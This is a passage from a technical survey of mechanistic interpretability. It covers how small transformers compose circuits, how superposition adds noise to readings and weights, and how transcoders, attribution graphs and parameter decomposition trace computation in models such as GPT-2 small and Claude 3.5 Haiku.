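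The losses are also hard to reconcile with modularity, because a module should keep working when another is added. The union of the swap and repeat circuits contains the entire repeat circuit but can no longer repeat a string. This may be partly because the union fixes the dropped activations at their averages on the swap task.

### Small transformers trained to combine

Researchers have traced how two small transformers solve compositional problems. Tang and colleagues used an encoder and a decoder with two layers each and eight heads in each attention layer. A typical prompt states that A is red, B is blue, D is pink and "A S D" gives "pink red", and asks for "B S A". The model has to infer that S swaps its two neighbours and answer "red blue". The model correctly answered 98% of 2,000 test prompts, whose combinations of definitions had not occurred in training.

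The circuit finds the first colour of the answer in five steps:

1. The A in the definitions attends to the A in the question and picks up its position there, which is third.
2. "Red" attends to the A beside it and picks up the same position.
3. In the example of S, "pink" attends to D and picks up D's position in "A S D", also third.
4. The decoder attends to "pink", the first colour in the example's output, and picks up "third" from it.
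5. An output head looks for a colour marked "third" in the question, finds "red" and copies it.

Ablating the heads for these steps removed the position information downstream, as the account predicts. Tang and colleagues also swapped the positions of A and B inside the first of these heads, which moved the output head's attention from "red" to "blue". The swap only partly controlled the answer, because other heads do similar work. Since the definition of S is in the prompt, the same heads can apply many different functions. These heads recombine pieces of information, so the experiment shows that a circuit can be reused, but not that two circuits can be joined.

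*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) comes closer to that. Its model has two layers with one head each, and an MLP block only in the second layer. It solves problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", with the sum taken modulo 59. The training data left out about 30% of the possible number pairs in every form, and never used certain variables in certain places. The model still solved 99.4% of test problems with unseen pairs and 99.6% of those with variables in unseen places.

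In the first layer, the position of 17 picks up the b before it, and the final "=" picks up the b from the sum. In the second layer, the query at "=" matches the key at 17, an example of Q- and K-composition together. The head attends to 17 and 19 and passes both to the MLP block, which adds them. If the problem is simply 17 + 19, the block receives almost the same vector. Exoo and colleagues computed the last part of the model on its own for every pair of numbers:

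logits = W_U · m(W_OV₂ e_a + W_OV₂ e_b)

Here e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two numbers, and m is the MLP block. This gave the right sum for 99.94% of pairs. The same addition circuit therefore works with numbers given directly and with numbers that another circuit looked up.

The model learned to add numbers in the first 5,000 training steps. Its accuracy on problems with variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when the second layer's QK circuit began matching variables. Between steps 14,500 and 16,000, it also learned to handle variables in places where they had not appeared during training. Exoo and colleagues showed mathematically that, in a simplified version of the model that already has the addition block and the first layer, training on one-variable problems pushes the second layer's QK circuit towards matching each variable with itself.

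The model still had to be trained on the combination. It learned to solve two-variable problems in general only if the training data contained at least roughly one such problem for every five with only numbers.

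## How does superposition make composition hard to read?

In superposition, a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions must overlap, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles. A component that reads one feature therefore also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Superposition also complicates circuit analysis, because components with unrelated functions are connected in the weights, and a single head or neuron can belong to many circuits.

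### The noise in one reading

Suppose that every feature has its own random direction of length one, and that the stream is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature, a component takes the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction. If the feature is active, its own direction contributes 1. Every other active feature contributes its overlap with that direction, which is typically about 1/√d and is as likely to be negative as positive. With k other features active, most of these contributions cancel, and the typical size of what remains is

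noise ≈ √(k/d)

For 20 other active features and the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, this is 0.16. The component reads about 1 ± 0.16 if the feature is present and 0 ± 0.16 if it is absent, so the two readings are nearly always distinguishable. Inactive features don't enter the formula, so a model can have many features in superposition as long as they are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

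The figure of 0.16 is an average. If all 20 overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to 20 × 0.036, or 0.72. Guarding against every such case takes many more dimensions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), a linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number active.

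A nonlinear reader can do better. If two features share one dimension, with the first writing +1 and the second −1, one reader can recover the first feature with ReLU(x) and another can recover the second with ReLU(−x). ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Both readers are exactly right when only one feature is active. When both features are active, their values cancel and both readers output 0, but this rarely happens if the features are sparse.

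Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small ReLU networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important and dropped the others. When the features were sparse, the network represented more than two, with some interference between them. The switch to superposition was abrupt, and the feature directions often formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

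### What the next component does with the noise

Noise of 0.16 does little harm in a single reading, but it can grow quickly when other components read the result. Suppose the model has 10,000 features, 20 of them active, and 10,000 linear components that each copy one feature to a new random direction. The 20 components that copy active features correctly write about 1. The other 9,980 should write nothing, but each writes noise of about 0.16. The squares of these noise values add up to 260, so together they interfere as much as 260 extra active features would.

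If we count only the copies, the noise for a component that reads one of them is √(280/768), or 0.60. After another round of copying, it rises to 2.2, more than twice the signal.

A threshold prevents most of this. If each component writes only the part of its reading above 0.5, about ten of the 9,980 idle components write anything. An MLP neuron can apply such a threshold, but an attention head with a fixed attention pattern can't, because it is linear.

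### How crowded the residual stream is

Elhage and colleagues (2021) argued that the residual stream's dimensions must be in very high demand. If each MLP block has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, the neurons before layer 25 of a 50-layer model outnumber the dimensions 100 to 1. The neurons in later layers that might read from them do too. Attention heads add to the demand. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small each write to 64 dimensions, so together they could fill all 768.

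Components that cancel earlier outputs would free up space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found some neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so they may delete what they read. Some heads attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrices, which would have a similar effect. Such a component could erase a signal between a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 9, and a composition score computed from those two heads would not show this.

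The neuron count is an argument about capacity and doesn't establish how many separate features a real stream holds. Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated properties, which could result from superposition or from perpendicular feature directions that aren't aligned with individual neurons. Shi and colleagues note that the relative contributions of such explanations have not been measured in a trained model. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that small groups of neurons represent some two-word phrases that no single neuron represents, which also fits either explanation.

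### Behaviours spread over heads and layers

In attention-head superposition, a model has more attention behaviours than heads, so it spreads one behaviour over several heads and uses each head for several behaviours. Suppose two heads attend to the same token, and one writes p + q while the other writes p − q. Together they add 2p to the residual stream because the q terms cancel, but an analyst who examined either head alone would think q was part of the behaviour.

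A head may also be able to detect more patterns than its rank suggests. A head needs one component of its QK matrix to test for one pair of vectors, and each head in GPT-2 small has 64 components. Franco and Crovella point out that a head can attend to more than 64 subspaces if it uses a small combination of components for each test.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to separate such mixtures. They replaced a transformer's attention layers with layers made of thousands of heads. Only a few of these heads are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. Some were cleaner and more specific versions of known types, such as induction heads and successor heads (which continue a series such as "Monday, Tuesday"). This suggests that the original heads combine several behaviours. But it doesn't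 prove that the model itself works in these narrower units, because the replacement layers were built to consist of many narrow heads.

Finding several heads that do the same job is also not enough to show that a model has more attention behaviours than heads. The backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit are partly spare capacity, and we would expect the opposite if heads were in short supply. Some experiments on shared heads provide more relevant evidence, that one head serves several tasks, but they don't show that the behaviours outnumber the heads.

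Computation can also spread over layers. In GPT-2 small's circuit for predicting later years, MLP blocks 9 to 11 all raise the scores of valid years, so no single block contains the whole comparison. In cross-layer superposition, each layer would write only part of a feature, and interference in one layer's part would cancel interference in another's. An analyst who studied the layers one at a time would find only fragments. Many methods for finding features are vulnerable to this problem because, as Shi and colleagues note, they look for features that belong to one layer. The year circuit shows that layers divide up work, but it does not show cross-layer superposition.

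### More functions than neurons

Besides storing features in superposition, a network might also compute more functions of them than it has neurons. The simplest way to combine features in pairs is to give each pair its own neuron. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the neuron computes their logical AND. Doing this for every pair among 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons.

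Hänni and colleagues showed that far fewer neurons can be enough if few features are active at once. Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features A and B, one averages the neurons connected to both.

For example, suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, each connected to any feature with a probability of 0.05. About 25 neurons are connected to both A and B. If only A and B are active, all 25 output 1, so their average output is 1. If only A and C are active, about one in 20 of these neurons is also connected to C and fires, so the average is about 0.05 when it should be 0. The errors for some pairs will be larger, but the layer roughly computes all 499,500 functions. Each neuron is connected to about 50 features, so it helps compute about 1,225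 of the functions. An analyst looking at one neuron would see it fire for more than a thousand unrelated pairs.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, with a fixed limit on the number of active features, the number of neurons needed for m features grows only as a power of log m, divided by the square of the permitted error ε. But the power is 8, and Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, ignoring constant factors, while one neuron per pair of features would take only 500 billion. So the theorem describes growth for very large m and can't be used to estimate what a network of realistic size could do. If the features arrive in superposition, the neurons also receive the resulting noise, and the width in the proof rises to about √m/ε².

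A layer whose weights can be set to compute any one of many sets of functions needs still more neurons, because the weights must specify which set it computes. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit proved that certain families of tasks with n outputs require on the order of n log n bits in the weights. At fixed depth and precision, the width must therefore grow at least roughly as √n. This limit does not apply to the layer that computes every pairwise AND, because that layer always computes the same set.

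These results also affect how to interpret linear probes, which test whether a direction in the activations predicts a property. A probe can succeed just by separating inputs that have a feature from those that don't, perhaps by a tiny margin. Hänni and colleagues use a stricter definition of representing a feature, which requires some direction to give a reading within ε of the feature's true value on every input. They showed that probes can succeed on each of two features even though no MLP layer can make a probe for their AND succeed.

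A probe can also find combinations that the model never uses. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights represents the AND of every pair of features. Finding "A and B" in a trained model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

### Keeping errors small over many layers

In a deep network, each layer's noise enters the next, as in the copying example. Hänni and colleagues' solution is to insert error-correction layers between the computing layers. Such a layer rounds noisy values back towards 0 or 1. The blog post *Rotations in Superposition* uses two neurons to round a single value x in this way:

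ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

The result is 0 for any x below 0.25 and 1 for any x above 0.75, so readings of 0.16 and 0.84 become exactly 0 and 1. A single neuron computing ReLU(2x − 1) would instead double a small error in an x near 1 at every layer.

With correction layers, a network with d neurons per layer can imitate a logic circuit about d^1.5 gates wide, using twice as many layers as the circuit has. The argument applies only when features are 0 or 1 and only a few are active at every stage, and the network may still fail on a negligible share of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

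Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea from logic gates to whole neural networks in *Circuits in Superposition*. They argued that T small networks, each with n parameters, can fit into one large network with roughly kTn parameters if only k of the small networks are active on any input. Capacity then depends on the large network's number of weights, not neurons. According to a note added in August 2025, some of the mathematics was wrong, though the main conclusions stand. The errors in the large network's computation grew too much over several layers.

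*Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected construction. The large network has D neurons per layer and holds T circuits of d neurons per layer, with z circuits active at a time. Each circuit neuron has several copies in the large network, and averaging the copies recovers its value. Neurons from different circuits share at most one neuron in the large network, so one active circuit can disturb at most one copy. The allocation changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

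Most of the noise travels through circuits that should be off. Active circuits leak into inactive ones, which leak back in the next layer. Without any suppression, this would multiply the error by about √(Td/D) per layer. In the construction, neurons that belong only to inactive circuits receive negative inputs, and the ReLU sets their outputs to zero. Noise then passes only through neurons that active circuits are using. It stops growing in the inactive circuits, and in the active ones it grows only with the square root of depth. From layer l = 2 onward, it is about

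√((l − 1) · z · T) · d/D

With 1,000 neurons per layer, 500 circuits of width 4 and one circuit active, the formula gives 0.09 at layer 2 and 0.20 at layer 6. If the circuits didn't share neurons, only 250 would fit. To keep the largest errors below the signal as well, the number of circuits T can be at most about D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. With one active circuit, that limit is 62,500, whereas the number of features the layer could store without computing on them grows exponentially with D.

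*Rotations in Superposition* tested the construction with weights set by hand. Each small circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector at each of six layers if a switch was on. At the sizes in the example above, it was already hard to fit about 500 circuits without noise ruining the computation in the first few layers. The theoretical limit omits constant factors, which evidently matter a lot at this size.

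The proof requires that few circuits are active at once and that inactive circuits do not pass on small disturbances. Plain rotations fail the second condition because they pass on even a tiny input, which is why each circuit had a switch. For simplicity, the proof also assumes that the neurons of inactive circuits are at zero and that different circuits have uncorrelated weights. The large network is a plain stack of MLP layers without attention, and the post does not establish whether softmax or layer normalisation could also reduce the noise.

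### Does training find these solutions?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never reach them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to the network's residual connection, which had mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others. They found that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

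Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained on the mean fourth power of the errors instead of the mean square. An uneven pair of errors, 0 and 1, has the same mean square as two errors of 0.71, but twice the mean fourth power. Their network learned only half of the 100 functions when trained with squared error, but learned all of them about equally well with the fourth power.

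Each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs, much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations caused by one input onto the neurons belonging to another, the network's largest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition. But the network has only one hidden layer, so no noise passes from one computing layer to the next. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn anything like correction layers.

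The evidence from language models is indirect. Slightly changing the activations in GPT-2 small often barely affects the output, which Hänni and colleagues call weak evidence for error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who changed the activations of large language models and found evidence of error correction for specific features. Error correction would help computation in superposition, but a network could resist small changes for other reasons.

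In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq doubts that current models come close to the theoretical limit. Citing very early results on GPT-2 small, he reports that a layer rarely seems to have more separate rank-one pieces of circuitry than neurons. If that holds up, models may contain far fewer circuits than the constructions permit.

### Connections that serve no function

Superposition also puts noise into the weights. If one feature writes along direction u and a later one reads along b, the weight connecting them is b·u. For random directions in GPT-2 small, this weight typically has a magnitude of about 0.036, even if the connection serves no purpose in the model. Olah, Turner and Conerly call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025).

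With 10,000 features on each side, there are 100 million weights to examine. Suppose that one useful connection has a weight of 0.1 and all the others are random. More than half a million of the others will be at least as large in magnitude, so discarding small weights won't isolate the useful one.

Olah and colleagues propose two ways to define the useless part, called interference weights. One compares each weight with the weight an ideal model without superposition would have. The other removes each weight in turn and measures how much worse the model does. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, they compared two training runs with different random starting weights and different random samples of training data. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs.

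Earlier work at Anthropic had found a similar pattern in the weights that connect features to the logits in two one-layer language models. For one feature, which responds to base64-encoded text, the useful and useless weights also overlapped in size. This resemblance suggests that interference weights occur in trained language models, but does not demonstrate it directly. Olah and colleagues call their work very preliminary and state all of its claims with low confidence.

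Removing each weight in turn to test whether it matters is impractical in a large model, because ten million features on each side would give 100 trillion weights. Olah and colleagues therefore tried measures of usefulness that needed less computation, such as a weight's average effect or how often it has any effect, in a toy model. These measures seemed much more promising for keeping the weights that help the model most than for finding every useful weight.

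Composition is also hard to read because one weight may serve several purposes. If two features share a dimension with opposite signs and the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 doubles both. That weight isn't the sum of a separate weight for each feature, although methods that split a model's weights into additive components usually assume it is.

The problem is much smaller for a single text. If 20 features are active on each side, only 400 of the 100 million weights connect active features. Anthropic's graphs of individual predictions, such as the one for "Aunt Sally", take advantage of this, and Olah and colleagues say they developed them mainly to avoid interference weights. But each graph explains only one prediction, and explaining the model's general behaviour still requires separating the useful weights from the rest.

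Even useless weights affect what the model does. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A circuit that omits them could explain how the model normally gets the right answer but not predict which unusual inputs will make it fail.

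## Can circuits be built from learned features instead of heads and MLP blocks?

If single heads and neurons take part in many unrelated computations, analysts can look for better units. The usual candidates are features learned from a model's activations so that only a few are active on any one token. A circuit also needs weights that connect these features, and an MLP block makes those weights hard to obtain.

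Path expansion works because matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so that M(a + b) = Ma + Mb, but an MLP neuron is nonlinear. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), where x is 0 until two earlier heads each add 1 to it. The neuron outputs 1, but with either head alone it would output 0. We can't split this output into one term for each head, so we can't follow each head's path separately through the neuron.

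Edge attribution patching handles MLP blocks by using the neuron's gradient, which gives an approximation near one input. But the gradient is 1 when both heads write and 0 when neither does, so it describes only the text being analyzed. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one text might show that this feature activates a later one, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

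### Replacing an MLP block with a transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the block with a transcoder, a wider layer that learns to produce the block's output from the block's input while keeping most of its own features inactive:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Feature i reads along the direction e_i, a row of the encoder W_enc, and writes along d_i, a column of the decoder W_dec. Its activation z_i says how strongly it is active. Training minimises

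‖m(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

where m(x) is the output of the real MLP block. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse match.

A transcoder also contains a ReLU, so a path still can't pass through it. But a path can end at a feature and a new one can start there, and everything between two features is linear. An active feature i adds z_i d_i to the residual stream, and a feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with e_j. So feature i contributes this much to the input of feature j:

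z_i · (e_jᵀ d_i)

Only z_i depends on the text. The factor e_jᵀ d_i comes from the weights and is the same for every text. If a head carries the information from position s to position t, its attention weight and its OV matrix enter the product:

A_ts · z_i · (e_jᵀ W_OV d_i)

For a chain of two heads, A₂A₁ replaces A and W_OV₂ W_OV₁ replaces W_OV, as in a virtual attention head. The resulting terms are those of a path expansion, except that a path can now start at a feature's decoder instead of the embedding and end at another feature's encoder instead of the unembedding. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that OV circuits and transcoders together form an exactly linear graph for a given input, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to find a circuit.

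Substituting token embeddings for d_i in the same formula gives the direct effect of every vocabulary token on a feature, without running the model. For one feature at the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "zyk" and "chenko", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder features are interpretable by comparing them with features from a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its own input instead of predicting the MLP block's output from it. They examined 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each was, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Both the difference and the sample are small, but the comparison gives no evidence that transcoders' usable weights come with less interpretable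 features.

### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to whole models. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of the MLP block in that layer and in every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here a^ℓ holds the activations of the features at layer ℓ, and ŷ^ℓ is the estimate of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can replace a series of similar features that would otherwise pass the same information up through the layers. In one comparison, paths from the tokens to the answer had an average length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

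They trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A graph for a single prompt then takes four steps:

1. Replace the output of every MLP block with the transcoder's estimate. This gives the replacement model.
2. Adjust it to the prompt. Run the original model and fix the attention patterns and the scaling in layer normalisation at the values they had there. Then add to each MLP output whatever the transcoder got wrong, as a constant. This gives the local replacement model.
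3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from s to t is the activation of s times the weight between them, summed over all routes through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold.
4. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output.

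Step 2 guarantees that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. The less the error terms contribute to the output, the better the transcoder.

Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If G is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over routes of any length, is

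G + G² + G³ + … = (I − G)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error term, and the feature gets half its input from a token embedding and half from another error term. The embedding's influence on the output is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the error terms account for the other 0.6. With the default settings, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, which typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

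The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One published graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". Attention heads first bring information about both numbers to the "=" token. From there, the graph has separate paths for the sum's last digit and its approximate size.

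On the last-digit path, some features respond to a number ending in 6 and others to a number ending in 9. Both feed a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which in turn feeds features for sums ending in 5. On the other paths, features for the rough size of the two numbers feed a feature for sums near 92. The last-digit and rough-size information combine in features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of "95".

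The feature for the pair 6 and 9 may look like an unnecessary step, but Ameisen and colleagues give an argument for why the model needs something like it. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Call the total f(a, b). Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If a feature that reads the two numbers directly is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive. The feature must then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. So no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model has to recognise particular pairs first.

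To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model by setting them to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for a final 6 weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which is what it would get by keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path.

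The weights between features also show how the circuit works on other sums. Most connections between the features used across 10,000 addition problems made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 get input from the feature for 6 and 9 and from one for 7 and 8.

Outside such a narrow domain, interference makes the weights much harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues sampled connections between features of the 18-layer model and checked them on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together reveals more meaningful connections. But this adjustment can also make tiny weights look important, and it handles inhibition badly because a feature that reliably switches another off is never active with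 it.

### How well the graphs fit the model

The largest transcoders gave these results:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs (normalised) | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Without correction for errors, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

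In one example graph for this model, where the next word is "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the tokens' share was 37%. Some graphs explain much less. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

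A graph also predicts how features affect one another. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in turn and compared its effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to it. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly.

Some of the agreement in such experiments comes from how the researchers run them. They freeze the attention patterns, so a feature's direct effect on the next one is linear and nearly certain to match the graph. Only the effects further downstream test the graph. In the case studies, they also chose the range of layers where the intervention had the most effect, and they often had to set features to negative values, not just zero, to change the answer.

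### A different route to the same output

The main objection to replacing MLP blocks with transcoders is that a transcoder might match the blocks' outputs without computing them the same way. This objection applies especially to cross-layer transcoders because their connections skip layers.

Suppose a model's first MLP block writes h whenever x is present, and its second block writes y whenever h is present. Separate transcoders for the two layers would need two features, one that turns x into h and one that turns h into y. A cross-layer transcoder needs only one, which reads x and writes h at the first layer and y at the second. If h only ever comes from x, this reproduces both blocks perfectly and incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, because only one feature is active. But the graph would show x leading directly to y. If an experimenter removed h between the two layers, the real model would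 stop writing y, but the replacement would still write it.

The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* reports a one-week project on a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit the researchers knew. The cross-layer transcoders rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, and commonly used sparsity penalties encouraged this. In real language models, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. This evidence is preliminary, and a disagreement between the two kinds of transcoder doesn't show which is wrong.

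Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case themselves. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the model should answer "Denmark". Per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph contained none of this. They write that if the original model does work this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to its mechanism.

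They also tested the objection more generally by making the same change to the activations in the original model and the local replacement model, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The differences grew a lot over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction errors but did slightly worse on this test. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so removing the connections that skip layers would not be enough to solve the problem.

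### Explaining where the heads attend

An attribution graph built with frozen attention patterns can't show why the heads attended where they did, which is sometimes the main thing that needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" mostly showed that the model had copied the letter from option B, but it didn't show how the model had picked that option.

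Kamath and colleagues filled this gap with the method that they also used on "Aunt Sally". They described the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, where feature s has direction v_s and activation a_s(i) at position i. Putting these sums into x_iᵀ W_QK x_j gives one term for every pair of features:

score(i, j) = Σ_s Σ_t a_s(i) · a_t(j) · (v_sᵀ W_QK v_t)

Other terms account for biases and for the part of the residual stream that the features don't capture. Like the weight between two transcoder features, each term has a matrix between two directions. A large positive term means that feature s at the query position makes the head attend more to positions where feature t is active.

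To connect the scores to a graph, one also has to know which heads carried each edge. If a feature s at position p_s feeds a feature t at position p_t in the next layer, head h accounts for

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) · A^h(p_t, p_s)

On the question about the war, the heads that carried "B" attended to option B because "correct answer" features were active there. These heads tended somewhat to attend to correct answers in any context, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Interventions on these features supported this account. But error terms hid most of the computation that identified 1945 as correct.

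In another example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set attends when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both sets changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", the queries contain a feature for numbers that are 5 apart, which matches the key at "5", and the model doesn't seem to compute 18 + 5.

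This method explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, there are 10,000 feature pairs to consider for one head. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream to limit each edge to a single layer of attention. As a result, their edges through MLP blocks depend on gradients again, which transcoders had avoided, and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

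Researchers have also tried to describe a head's computation across prompts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) starts from the same kind of sum over pairs of features and treats each term as a rule that one feature followed later by another makes an output feature more or less likely. Generalising from a few prompts is risky, though. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes HeadVis, a tool for examining heads, and notes that a head's behaviour can look quite different on broad data than on a particular dataset.

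### Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders both learn new functions and fit them to a model's activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that these functions have a different form from the model's own. This makes it hard to relate the explanation to the model's weights, or to know which weights to edit to change a behaviour predictably.

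Parameter decomposition avoids the substitution by writing the weights as a sum of parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the attribution-based version, in which the parts should add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. In training, the method estimates which parts matter most on an input, runs the network again with only those, and penalises any change in the output.

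*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same aims in a way that scales better. It splits each weight matrix into pieces of rank one:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

This decomposition resembles the singular value decomposition, but it can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition. During training, the method removes random amounts of the pieces that seem unnecessary for a given input and checks that the output stays the same.

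Being able to remove the unneeded pieces in any combination matters because removing them all together can hide their individual effects. If two pieces add 3 and −3 to an output, removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed them together would count both as unused, even though removing just one changes the output by 3. Removing pieces at random would catch this case but can miss errors spread over many pieces. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded pieces each change the output by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. Removing each piece with probability one half typically changes the output by 0.5, but removing exactly the 50 that push it upwards changes it by 5.

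Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train against removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. They applied this method, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Most earlier tests used toy models with known mechanisms, although one group decomposed a single layer of GPT-2 small.

In the attention layers, the pieces usually span several heads. One piece of a query matrix responds to some forms of verbs such as "is", and combines with a piece of a key matrix to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits of pieces for closing brackets and for choosing between "his" and "her", and rewrote by hand some of the weights the model uses to predict emotions.

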